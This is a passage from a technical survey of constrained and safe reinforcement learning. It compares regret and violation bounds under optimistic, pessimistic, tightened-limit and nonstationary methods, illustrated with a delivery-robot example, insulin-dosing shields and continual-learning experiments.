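2. It puts a confidence interval around each average and each transition probability. After n visits, the width of an interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n.
3. It assumes the highest rewards, the lowest costs and the most favourable transitions that the intervals allow, and solves a linear program for the best policy.
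4. It runs that policy for one episode and adds the results to its records.

An action with little data looks attractive, so the agent tries it. Either the action is as good as it looks, or the estimate falls and the agent stops choosing it. If the intervals are correct, optimism about cost also ensures that the best feasible policy always appears feasible, so the linear program always has a solution.

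The price is a run of early violations. Suppose the delivery robot knows its rewards but not its costs, which lie between 0 and 10 a day. With the Hoeffding margin from the section on testing, the lowest plausible cost of the fast route after n trips is its measured average minus 12.2/√n. If the average is 4, this figure stays below the limit of 2 for the first 37 trips. The robot therefore goes fast on each of the first 38 days and exceeds its limit by 76 units in total. (The real algorithms use wider intervals, so that all of them hold at once throughout training, and this lengthens the unsafe period.)

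The total violation grows more slowly as data accumulates. Every policy the linear program returns meets the limit under the optimistic estimates, so its true cost can exceed the limit by at most the error in those estimates. For a single action, that error is at most w/√k in episode k, for some constant w, and summing over K episodes gives at most 2w√K. No term is negative, so none cancel. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the paper bounds both positive regret and positive violation by about H²√(S³AK), ignoring constants and logarithms. These bounds require only that a feasible policy exists.

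The paper's two multiplier methods need less computation and also have square-root bounds, but only for the signed totals. They don't require each policy to meet the limit even on the estimates, so a policy can be far over it while the multiplier is still adjusting. The paper left open whether such methods could have similar bounds for totals that don't allow cancellation.

### Pessimism about cost

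*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that is optimistic about reward but assumes the highest plausible cost. If its confidence intervals are correct, any policy that meets the limit under this assumption actually meets it. At first there may be no such policy, because the agent adds its uncertainty at every step, which can make even a safe policy look too costly. The agent therefore needs to know in advance one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. It uses only that policy until the pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. It then chooses among all policies that meet the limit under the pessimistic estimate.

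Pessimism can stop the agent from exploring. Suppose the delivery robot can stay home, knows its rewards, and assumes a cost of 10 for any route it hasn't tried. At first it goes fast with probability 0.2, which earns 2, rather than slow with probability 0.2, which earns 1.2. As it learns that the fast route costs about 4, it raises the probability towards ½ and earns nearly 5. The slow route still appears to cost 10, so the robot never tries it and never finds the lottery that earns 7⅓. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add an extra bonus to the reward of uncertain actions. The bonus has to be larger when the known safe policy is closer to the limit.

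With this bonus, all the agent's policies are provably feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Regret still grows only as √K.

### Tightening the limit

A designer can also make room for errors by training the agent with a limit of d − κ instead of d. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, use a fixed κ to find a policy that earns within ε of the best return without exceeding the limit. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method. But their agent learns from a simulator that it can start in any state, and the guarantee covers only the final policy, so an agent learning in the real world could still do harm during training.

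Liu and colleagues also tighten the limit for agents that don't know a safe policy. They reduce the tightening in episode k roughly as 1/√k, so its total over K episodes grows as √K and offsets the total error. The cumulative violation then stays below a constant however long training lasts. They call this "bounded" violation, but they sum the signed violations before replacing a negative total with zero, so safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones.

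In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) tighten the constraint in each later episode enough to cover nearly all the possible error in that episode, so they don't rely on slack in some episodes to cancel violations in others. To prevent oscillation, they also use the entropy bonus and the shrinking multiplier described in the section on training. Positive violation then grows no faster than logarithmically, but the tightening shrinks so slowly that regret grows as K^(5/6).

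*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) settled the open question about multiplier methods. Its multiplier is zero when the optimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and otherwise takes a fixed value high enough that no unsafe policy can score above the best feasible one. For the delivery robot, a multiplier of 5 would be enough, because going fast every day would then score 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, compared with 7⅓ for the lottery. Apart from estimation errors, unsafe policies therefore can't offset losses elsewhere.

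| Method | Main assumption about safe policies | Regret | Violation | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, linear program | A feasible policy exists | √K | √K | No |
| The same paper, multipliers | A strictly feasible policy exists | √K | √K | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, pessimistic | The agent knows a strictly feasible policy | √K | None | No |
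| Liu and colleagues, tightened limit | The agent knows the cost of a strictly feasible policy, but not the policy | √K | Constant | Yes |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | A strictly feasible policy exists | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | No |
| Stradi and colleagues | The agent knows the largest margin any policy achieves | √K | √K | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | A strictly feasible policy exists, and its margin sets the cap on the multiplier | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | No |

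Halving the average violation per episode takes four times as many episodes with a √K bound and about 20,000 times as many with a K^0.93 bound.

### What a small margin costs

Suppose some policy π̄ has a cost of d − φ, which is below the limit d by a margin φ, and earns G less than the best feasible policy. If the designer tightens the limit by κ, the agent can meet the new limit by following π̄ with probability κ/φ and the best policy otherwise. This lowers the expected return by Gκ/φ, so the designer can keep the loss to at most ε by choosing κ = εφ/G. The agent then has to estimate costs to within about κ. This takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/κ², or G²/(ε²φ²), so halving the margin φ quadruples the number of episodes needed.

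*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that, for the hardest discounted problems, any algorithm that must return a feasible policy needs a number of samples proportional to 1/φ². For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm whose sample requirement also grows as 1/φ².

If the designer accepts a small excess over the limit, the agent needs about as many episodes as it would without a limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for the agent to come within ε of the best return while exceeding the limit by at most ε. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, the bound rises to SAH⁵/(ε²φ²), which is H²/φ² times as large. For episodes of 100 steps and a margin φ of 5, the bound is 400 times as large.

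Many of these algorithms need the margin as an input, but an operator rarely knows it before training. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) acknowledges that the margin is hard to estimate and notes that any positive lower bound on it is enough, though a smaller bound requires more data. An operator who overestimates the margin loses the guarantee.

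### Realistic numbers of episodes

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 squares, with four possible moves, 20 moves per episode and a cost of at most 1 per move. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound H²√(S³AK) is 800,000√K. But even a robot that behaves as badly as possible exceeds its limit by at most 20 per episode, or 20K over K episodes. The bound falls below 20K only after 1.6 billion episodes, or about 3,000 years at one episode a minute. If each move can lead to only five squares, a sharper form of the bound falls below 20K after 80 million episodes, or about 150 years.

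The pessimistic method has a similar problem. It uses only the safe policy for at most about H⁴S³A/φ² episodes, for margins up to 1. With a margin of 1, this bound is 640 billion episodes on the same grid. The agent would be safe throughout, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it learns anything useful in the operator's lifetime.

Newer bounds are much lower. Under the 2026 formula that allows a small excess over the limit, the robot can get within 1 unit of the best return and of the limit in about 3.2 million episodes. If the robot must not exceed the limit and the margin is 2, the figure is 320 million episodes, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

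A bound that doesn't grow with K can also be very large. Zuo and colleagues assume the worst possible outcome in each of the early episodes, when the tightened limit may be impossible to meet. The number of such episodes grows at least as fast as H⁹, which is about two million for five-step episodes. Reducing the tightening to a tenth also takes about a million times as many episodes.

Their experiments used 20 states and five-step episodes. They multiplied the theoretical tightening by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. With this change, the violation stayed near zero while two other methods oscillated. When they removed the entropy bonus and the shrinking of the multiplier, the oscillations returned. The results are good evidence for the design, but the theorem doesn't cover a tightening 100,000 times smaller than the one in its proof. Similarly, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained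 MDPs* reports that its theoretical settings need many episodes to show a benefit, so its plots use settings chosen by experiment.

All these bounds have to hold for the hardest problem of a given size, and agents usually learn much faster. The bounds don't guarantee that faster learning, so an operator who counts on it is relying on experience with similar problems.

### Continuous systems

A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the agent can't keep a count for each one. It has to assume that similar states behave similarly. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, where each function is a possible law of motion for the system. Their algorithm draws a sample of these laws and looks for a policy that meets a tightened limit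 under all of them. If it draws enough, at least one is probably close to the true law, so the policy is probably safe in the real system.

Most exploration methods add a bonus, which designers have to tune, for visiting unfamiliar states. Vignola and colleagues instead require each run to provide a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest predicted reward meets that minimum, the agent uses it.

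They prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning is feasible and the agent finds a nearly optimal one after finitely many episodes. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a prior model whose error is smooth and has a known bound B. It also requires a starting policy that is safe by a margin under every law of motion the prior allows, which is a stronger requirement than the known safe policy in Liu and colleagues' method. If the prior model comes from a simulator, B limits how much the simulator can differ from reality, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets B too low.

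The number of sampled laws required can also be enormous. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of about 3 × exp(mB²/2) samples for a state described by m numbers, and more if the match has to be close. With B = 2, that is about 9,000 for a cart and pole described by four numbers, and 79 billion for a drone described by twelve. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case figure and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. They also tested the approach on a real robot. For larger problems they replace the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

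### Hidden states

The theory is less advanced when the agent can't observe the whole state, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian from the delivery robot. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* gives the first bounds for this setting that cover both lost reward and violation after a finite amount of training. The agent treats its last few observations and actions as if they were the state. This works if old information loses its relevance, so the paper assumes that each new observation reduces the influence of earlier beliefs by at least a fraction q. With a memory of l steps, the error in the expected cost is then at most:

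2(1 − q)^l / (1 − γ)²

Lowering the limit by this amount makes up for the error. For q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the error falls below 0.1 with a memory of 11 steps. But with the five possible observations and four actions in the paper's 7 × 7 grid test, there are about 10¹⁵ different memories of that length, and the algorithm stores a separate rule for each. The guarantee also covers only the average over all the policies used in training, so some can exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. The paper leaves safe exploration and guarantees for the final policy to future work.

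### Neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning breaks several of these assumptions. The confidence intervals for finite problems narrow only when the agent revisits the same state many times. Even a 10 × 10 pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible values, so a robot with a camera may never see the same image twice. If the agent counted visits to images, it would consider almost every action dangerous forever if it were pessimistic, and almost every action safe if it were optimistic.

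Designers often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. This can help, but it is not a confidence interval, because networks that all learned from data recorded in daylight may agree on the cost of a street at night and all be wrong. The theorems also assume that the algorithm can reliably evaluate or optimise a policy on its estimates, but training a neural network may stop at a poor policy.

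Finally, the bounds in this section assume that the environment does not change while the agent learns. After 10,000 quiet days on one street, the delivery robot has a narrow confidence interval around a low average cost. If a school opens there the next morning, the interval is still just as narrow around an average that is now wrong.

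## What can be guaranteed when the environment changes

If costs can change without warning, no algorithm can always keep its average cost within the limit and also earn as much as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, using a game with only one state and two actions. Later guarantees avoid this impossibility by limiting how much the environment changes or by comparing the agent with a less demanding reference policy.

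### A game with no winning strategy

In each round, a player chooses top or bottom while an opponent, who stands for the environment, chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Bottom | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The player's long-run average cost must be at most 0. Playing top always earns more reward, but it has a positive cost when the opponent plays right. If the opponent plays right in half of the rounds, a player who knew this in advance could play top every time, with an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 1. If the opponent always plays right, the player can play top only half the time and earns an average reward of 0. The best plan therefore depends on how many more times the opponent will play left.

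The opponent plays right until the player has chosen top in at most 3/4 of all rounds so far. It then plays left for as many rounds as it just played right, and repeats the cycle.

A player who respects the limit can't keep the opponent playing right forever. In a long enough run of right rounds, the player has to choose bottom about half the time to keep the average cost at 0, which brings the share of top below 3/4.

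Suppose a cycle ends at round t. The opponent has played left and right equally often, so choosing top throughout would have met the limit and earned 1 per round. But the opponent last switched to left at round t/2 or later, and by then the player had chosen bottom in at least a quarter of the rounds. The player therefore earned 0 or less in at least t/8 rounds, so the average reward is at most 7/8. However long the game lasts, the player's average at the end of every cycle is at least 1/8 below what always choosing top would have earned.

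The environment can cause such a loss without reacting to the player. Suppose it plays right for 1,000 rounds and then left for 1,000. A player who is within the limit after the first 1,000 rounds has chosen top in at most half of them and has earned at most 0. Even if the player then earns 1 in every remaining round, the average over all 2,000 rounds is at most ½. A player who had relied on the later switch to left would have averaged 1, but would have broken the limit if the environment had kept playing right.

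### Targets that remain attainable

Let q be the share of rounds in which the opponent plays right. The best reward in hindsight is 1 for q up to ½ and then falls to 0 at q = 1. Mannor and colleagues prove that the player can attain the highest convex curve that lies on or below the curve of best rewards. In their game, this convex curve is the straight line 1 − q, so when q is ½ the player can guarantee a reward of ½, compared with 1 in hindsight. When there is only one constraint, the player cannot attain any higher continuous curve.

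The player can reach this target with calibrated forecasts. When forecasts are calibrated, the opponent plays "right" in about 70% of the rounds for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of "right". In each round, the player makes the choice that would earn the most within the limit if the forecast were exact. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute such forecasts for games in general.

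If only the rewards change, the best reward in hindsight is already a convex function of the opponent's choices, so the player can attain it in full. For example, a delivery robot's fees may vary from day to day while the dangers of its routes stay the same. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) show that regret and positive violation can both grow more slowly than the number of episodes in constrained MDPs where rewards change arbitrarily but costs come from a fixed distribution.

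Other researchers have extended this to problems with too many states to list, assuming that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on known features. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, proved bounds of K^(3/4) for K episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) has since improved the rate to √K, which is the best possible.

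### Variation budgets and restarts

When costs change too, one way to recover a guarantee is to cap the total change. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, add up how far the rewards, costs, transition probabilities and best policy move from each episode to the next. The total, B, must stay within a variation budget that the designer knows in advance. The school that opened on the robot's quiet street adds to this total only on its first day, although the street remains more dangerous afterwards.

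Their algorithm is a primal-dual method, like those in the section on training. After each episode, it adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ using optimistic estimates of reward and cost. It discards the data behind these estimates at fixed intervals and, at other fixed intervals, resets the policy so that all actions are equally likely. Without this reset, an agent that had almost stopped trying an action would be slow to discover that the action had improved. But the reset is a serious drawback for a physical robot, which would go back to choosing actions at random, including dangerous ones. The theorem includes the resulting violations in its total but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen.

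A rough calculation shows how often to restart. If the agent restarts every W episodes, it has to learn from scratch K/W times. Each time it accumulates an error of about √W, for a total of K/√W. Outdated data add at most about BW to the error, because a change can distort the estimates until the next restart, up to W episodes later. The two totals are equal when W = (K/B)^(2/3), which makes each K^(2/3)B^(1/3). For a million episodes and B = 8, the agent should restart about every 2,500 episodes. Ding and Lavaei use this interval for resetting the policy and a longer one, which depends on the number of states and actions, for discarding data.

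This calculation needs a value for B. If the designer underestimates B, the agent relies on outdated data for too long, and if the designer overestimates it, the agent discards data that are still useful. Ding and Lavaei leave the case where B is unknown to future work.

They also need one of two assumptions about the limits. One is a uniform margin: in every episode, some policy has a cost at least φ below that episode's limit, and the designer knows φ. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and an episode has H steps, the optimal multiplier is then at most H/φ in every episode. This follows from the earlier bound on multipliers, since no two returns differ by more than H. The algorithm caps λ at 2H/φ. With 20 steps and a margin of 2, for example, the optimal multiplier is at most 10 and the cap is 20. When the agent can keep a table of all states and actions, regret and violation both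 grow as K^(2/3)B^(1/3)/φ, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem.

The alternative requires knowing how much the costs and transitions will change between restarts. Some policy must still be feasible in every episode, but it needs no margin. The optimal multiplier may then have no upper limit, so the algorithm shrinks λ slightly at each update. It also lowers its cost estimates to allow for the expected change, so that a large multiplier can't magnify errors in them. The designer can choose regret of K^(2/3) with violation of K^(5/6), K^(3/4) for both, or rates in between. Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for power grids, where operators have forecasts of demand, and for problems where only the rewards change.

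Both versions let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Ding and Lavaei justify this with supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only have to balance in the long run, but the argument doesn't extend to collisions.

### Distance from a fixed environment

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure change differently. They look for the fixed table of costs that comes closest to the real costs over the whole run:

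C_cost = min over fixed tables c of Σₖ Σ |cₖ(s, a) − c(s, a)|

Here cₖ(s, a) is the average cost of action a in state s during episode k, and the inner sum runs over all states and actions. They define the same quantity for rewards and call the larger of the two the corruption, C. If one cost is 0.5 higher than usual on 40 days and nothing else changes, C is 20. The transition probabilities are unknown but must not change.

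If the agent knows C, it can use the optimistic linear program from the previous section with wider confidence intervals. After n visits to a state and action, the margin is:

w/√n + C/n + C/K

The first term allows for chance, as before. The second term is C/n, because unusual episodes can change the sum of the n recorded costs by at most C, and so their average by at most C/n. With C = 20, this term is 0.2 after 100 visits and 0.02 after 1,000. The last term covers the difference between the fixed table and the true average over all K episodes.

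Adding up these margins over the whole run gives about √K for the first term, C ln K for the second and C for the third. So regret and positive violation are both of order √K + C, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. This bound is consistent with the impossibility result because C can grow as fast as K. In the game above, the cost of top is −1 in half of the rounds and 1 in the others. Its distance from any fixed value between −1 and 1 averages 1 per round, so C is at least K.

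If the designer's value for C is too high, the agent is too optimistic about costs, and the bound on violation grows with the designer's value instead of the true one. If the value is too low, the bound on violation still holds, but the narrower intervals may exclude the best policy, which weakens the bound on regret.

When C is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on). Fourteen copies are enough for 10,000 episodes. In each episode, a supervising algorithm picks one copy at random, follows its policy and gives the results to that copy alone. Over time, it becomes more likely to pick copies whose policies earn more reward and appear to exceed the limit less. To compare them, it subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of violation. This penalty is slightly higher than H/φ when there is a single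 limit, and it works like the fixed multiplier in the previous section. The bounds are still of order √K + C, but with larger factors, including the square of the number of limits. The designer needs to know a lower bound on the margin φ instead of C.

### The policy used for comparison

A regret bound also depends on the policy it uses as a reference. In the game above, suppose the opponent plays left and right equally often:

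| Reference policy | When it must meet the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | On average over the run | 1 |
| Free to change every round | In every round | ½ |
| Fixed | In every round | ¼ |

The 2024 corruption bound measures regret against the fixed policy in the top row, which is called static regret. Ding and Lavaei use the reference in the middle row, which gives dynamic regret. A player who earns ½ per round has no dynamic regret but a static regret of K/2. Dynamic regret can also be the larger of the two. If two harmless routes alternate so that each day one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, a fixed policy earns ½ per day on average, while a policy that switches daily can earn 1.

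The bottom row shows how an algorithm can have good guarantees even when costs change arbitrarily. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret and positive violation both grow only as √K, with no cap on how much the costs change. The fixed reference policy has to be feasible in every episode, so the agent can match it without relying on easier episodes later. This requirement can make the reference very weak. For example, if each road in a city is dangerous on at least one day of the year, the only feasible reference may be staying home all year.

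The algorithm keeps a running total of positive violation, which never decreases, and penalizes further violation with a weight that grows exponentially with this total. The proof uses the exponential as a Lyapunov function. After each episode, the agent also has to learn the cost of every action in every state, including actions it didn't take. A robot that records only its own near-collisions doesn't have this information.

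Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, need only the costs of the actions taken, but guarantee only a fraction of the best reward. They scale costs so that the limit is 0 and every cost is between −1 and 1. Suppose some policy costs at most −φ at every step of every episode. If the agent follows it with probability 1/(1 + φ) and any other policy with probability φ/(1 + φ), the expected cost per step is at most:

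−φ/(1 + φ) + φ/(1 + φ) = 0

This mixture is safe however the environment changes. If rewards are never negative, it earns at least φ/(1 + φ) of what the other policy earns. This fraction is one fifth when φ = 0.25 and never exceeds one half. The algorithm's total reward falls short of the same fraction of the best unconstrained reward by at most about √K.

The same algorithm does better when costs come from a fixed distribution. Regret against the best feasible policy and positive violation then both grow as √K, even without a margin. The user doesn't have to specify whether the distribution is fixed. The algorithm uses plain averages of past costs until the total violation is too large to be due to chance, and then gives recent costs more weight. When costs change arbitrarily, violation still grows as √K, but only when it is counted so that safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

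### Bandit problems

A bandit problem, such as the delivery robot's choice of route, has only one state. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, show that in such problems C needs to include only the changes in costs, so rewards can change arbitrarily. If the agent learns after each round what every action would have cost, regret and positive violation are both of order √K + C, and the agent doesn't need to know C.

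If the agent learns only the cost of the action it took, the bound on regret rises to √K + C√K. The agent may have tried a good action only a few times, so a few unusual rounds can make that action look unsafe for a long time. To prevent this, the algorithm first tries every action √K times, safe or not. Corruption can then shift each action's average by at most C/√K, which adds up to C√K over K rounds. With 10,000 rounds and C = 100, this is 10,000, the most the agent could lose. The researchers conjecture that regret must grow faster than √K in some such problems.

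*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) measures regret against a reference policy that may change every round and must be feasible every round. The paper bounds regret over K rounds by the smaller of √(PK) and V^(1/3)K^(2/3), where P is the total distance the reference policy moves and V is the total change in rewards. Total violation grows as √K, but safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in that total.

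The bound that uses V can't be correct as stated, because V leaves out changes in costs. Suppose a hidden coin toss each morning makes one of two roads safe, with a cost 0.1 below the limit, and the other dangerous, with a cost 1 above it. Taking either road earns a reward of 1, while staying home earns nothing and has a cost 0.1 below the limit. The reference policy takes the safe road and earns 1 every day. The rewards never change, so V is 0. But a robot that can't see the coin exceeds the limit by 0.45 on average whenever it goes out. To keep its long-run average cost within the limit, it must stay home on at least 9 days in 11, so its regret grows in proportion to K. The bound that uses P is consistent with this example, because the reference policy changes roads on about half of the days.

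### Comparing the bounds

| Method | Reference policy | When the reference must meet the limit | Regret | Violation | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known margin | Changes | Every episode | K^(2/3)B^(1/3) | K^(2/3)B^(1/3) | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Fixed | On average | √K + C | √K + C | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed | Every episode | √K | √K | No |
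| Stradi and colleagues, 2025, arbitrary costs | A fraction of the best fixed policy's reward | Never | √K | √K | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2026, only own costs observed | Fixed | On average | √K + C√K | √K + C | No |
| Si Salem | Changes | Every round | √(PK) | √K | Yes |

A lower power of K in this table doesn't imply a better algorithm, because the bounds measure different things. For example, restarting suits lasting changes better than wider confidence intervals do, but the order reverses for brief disturbances. Suppose one cost changes by 1 halfway through a run of 10,000 days and stays there. The costs then contribute 1 to B and 5,000 to C. Counting only this contribution and leaving out constants, the bound for restarting, K^(2/3)B^(1/3), is about 460, and the bound for wider intervals, √K + C, is 5,100. If the cost instead changes on 100 separate days and returns to normal after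 each one, it contributes 200 to B and 100 to C, and the two bounds are about 2,700 and 200.

For some realistic changes, a bound may give no information at all. The 2026 bandit paper gives exact constants for the case where the agent learns the cost of every action. With three actions, one limit and 95% confidence, positive violation over K rounds is at most:

2 + 2C + C ln K + 16 √(K ln(60K))

Costs are scaled so that no round can exceed the limit by more than 1, so the total violation over 10,000 rounds is at most 10,000. The bound is about 5,800 when C is 0, and it passes 10,000 when C reaches about 370. If the cost of one action rises by 0.2 halfway through and stays there, C is 1,000, so the bound is useless. A longer run doesn't help, because the same change halfway through a million rounds gives C = 100,000 and a bound of about 1.65 million, when the violation can't exceed 1 million.

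After a lasting change, Ding and Lavaei's bound becomes informative only in extremely long runs. The robot from the previous section makes 20 moves per episode on a grid of 100 squares, with a margin of 2 and B = 20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for this robot falls below the largest possible violation only after about 72 billion episodes.

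## Detecting and handling change in practice

The bounds for changing environments are too loose to protect a robot that works for a few thousand days, so its operator has to notice a change and respond to it.

### The delivery robot on ice

One winter morning, ice raises the expected cost of the delivery robot's fast route from 4 to 7. The slow route's cost of 1, the rewards and the limit of 2 stay the same.

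| Response | Days on the fast route | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old lottery | 1 in 3 | 3 | 7⅓ |
| Retrain with the old multiplier, 4/3, as a fixed penalty | None | 1 | 6 |
| Calculate a new lottery | 1 in 6 | 2 | 6⅔ |

If the operator changes nothing, the robot exceeds its limit by 1 unit a day on average. Its reward doesn't change, so an operator who watches only the reward will not notice.

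In the new best lottery, replacing a slow day with a fast one adds 4 to the reward and 6 to the cost. The correct multiplier is therefore 2/3, half its value before the ice. It fell even though the danger rose, because each extra unit of cost now brings less reward.

With a penalty fixed at 4/3, the fast route is worth 10 − 28/3 = 2/3 and the slow route 4⅔, so the retrained robot always goes slow. This is safe, but it gives up 2/3 of a unit of reward a day. But a fixed penalty is not always safe. Suppose road repairs, instead of ice, had made the fast route safer and lowered its cost from 4 to 3. The correct multiplier would then be 2. With the penalty still at 4/3, the fast route would be worth 6 and the slow route 4⅔, so the robot would go fast every day and exceed its limit.

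### The delay of an adaptive multiplier

Suppose the robot takes the best route at the current multiplier each day, and the multiplier moves by 0.01 per unit of cost above or below the limit. If the multiplier is 4/3 when the ice arrives, the robot goes slow for about 67 days while the multiplier falls to 2/3. It loses some reward but does no extra harm.

The result is worse after a long period in which the fast route's cost stayed below 2 and the multiplier fell to 0. When ice raises the cost to 7, each fast day exceeds the limit by 5 and raises the multiplier by only 0.05. The robot goes fast for 14 days before the multiplier passes 2/3, and exceeds its limit by a total of 70 units. With a step size of 0.1, it would go fast for only 2 days and exceed the limit by 10 units, but ordinary noise would also move the multiplier more. If the program updated the multiplier only once every 20 episodes,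 there would be 280 unsafe episodes at the original step size.

Girstl and colleagues used a different update in an experiment where the costly areas changed during training. They raised the multiplier by 0.01 after each episode that broke the limit, however large the violation, and lowered it by 0.01 after any other. On the icy road, this rule would take 67 days and 335 units of excess cost to raise the multiplier to 2/3. The robot would then alternate between the two routes, at an average cost of 4. The equal steps up and down balance when half of the episodes break the limit, whether or not the average cost is within it.

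### What remains of a Lyapunov bound

A change in the environment can weaken a Lyapunov bound in the same way as the prediction errors described earlier. If the change violates the Lyapunov inequality by up to 0.1 per step over 10 expected steps, a ceiling of 5 rises to 6. The violation can come from changes in the robot's movements as well as in the costs. For example, an extra 2% chance of sliding into a street where the Lyapunov value is 5 higher adds 0.1 to the violation at that step. If ice also lengthens the expected trip to 15 steps, the ceiling rises to 6.5.

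Training with a lower limit can again make up for the error, but only if the operator predicts its size before the change. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists as an open problem whether learned certificates remain valid when conditions change.

The operator needs less information if the change affects only a known place. Suppose the robot reaches an icy bridge on at most 2% of trips, and no trip can add more than 50 to the cost after that point. The ceiling then rises by at most 0.02 × 50 = 1, however the ice affects the robot. *VeRecycle* (2025) recalculates a related kind of certificate, for the probability that a system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states. The recalculation requires knowing where the change happened but not what changed.

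### Frozen policies on new patients

Trained neural networks can fail in the same way as the old lottery. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned from one patient and then treated nine others whose bodies responded differently. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept the training patient's blood sugar in the healthy range 87% of the time, but the new patients' only 77% of the time. For a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the figure fell from 85% to 75%. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. The eighth had less room to decline because it had kept its training patient in range only 37% of the time.

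Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. A model that adapts to the patient's recent history predicts the effect of several doses and meals. The shield discourages those predicted to take blood sugar below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, time in range rose by about 14 points for both algorithms. For those without a pump, the Lagrangian method gained only 4 points, and blood sugar fluctuated more.

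If the model overestimates blood sugar by more than 10 with probability at most α, any action the shield permits provably keeps the patient above the limit with probability at least 1 − α over the period of the prediction. The shield used in the tests was looser, making a flagged action less likely without ruling it out. It also ignored the predictions when blood sugar was already between 60 and 80, because small errors there led to repeated overcorrection, so the theorem doesn't cover some of the most dangerous moments. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also depends on prediction. Its bound on risk requires a well-calibrated estimate of the model's error, and a bound of zero would require complete knowledge of how the system behaves.

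### Learning through damage

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep learning as conditions change. Two simulated running robots, a half-cheetah and an ant, lost or regained legs every million steps and had to stay below a speed limit. A robot arm switched every two million steps between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer. A coffee mug stood in its way, and the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees. The agents knew when each change happened, and the limits applied only to average costs.

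The paper's method, Safe EWC, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It also subtracts 5 times the cost from the reward, which is equivalent to fixing the multiplier at 5. The table gives averages over five runs. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a fraction of the performance the agent had gained by learning it.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
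|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO, standard multiplier | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| PPO, PID multiplier | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
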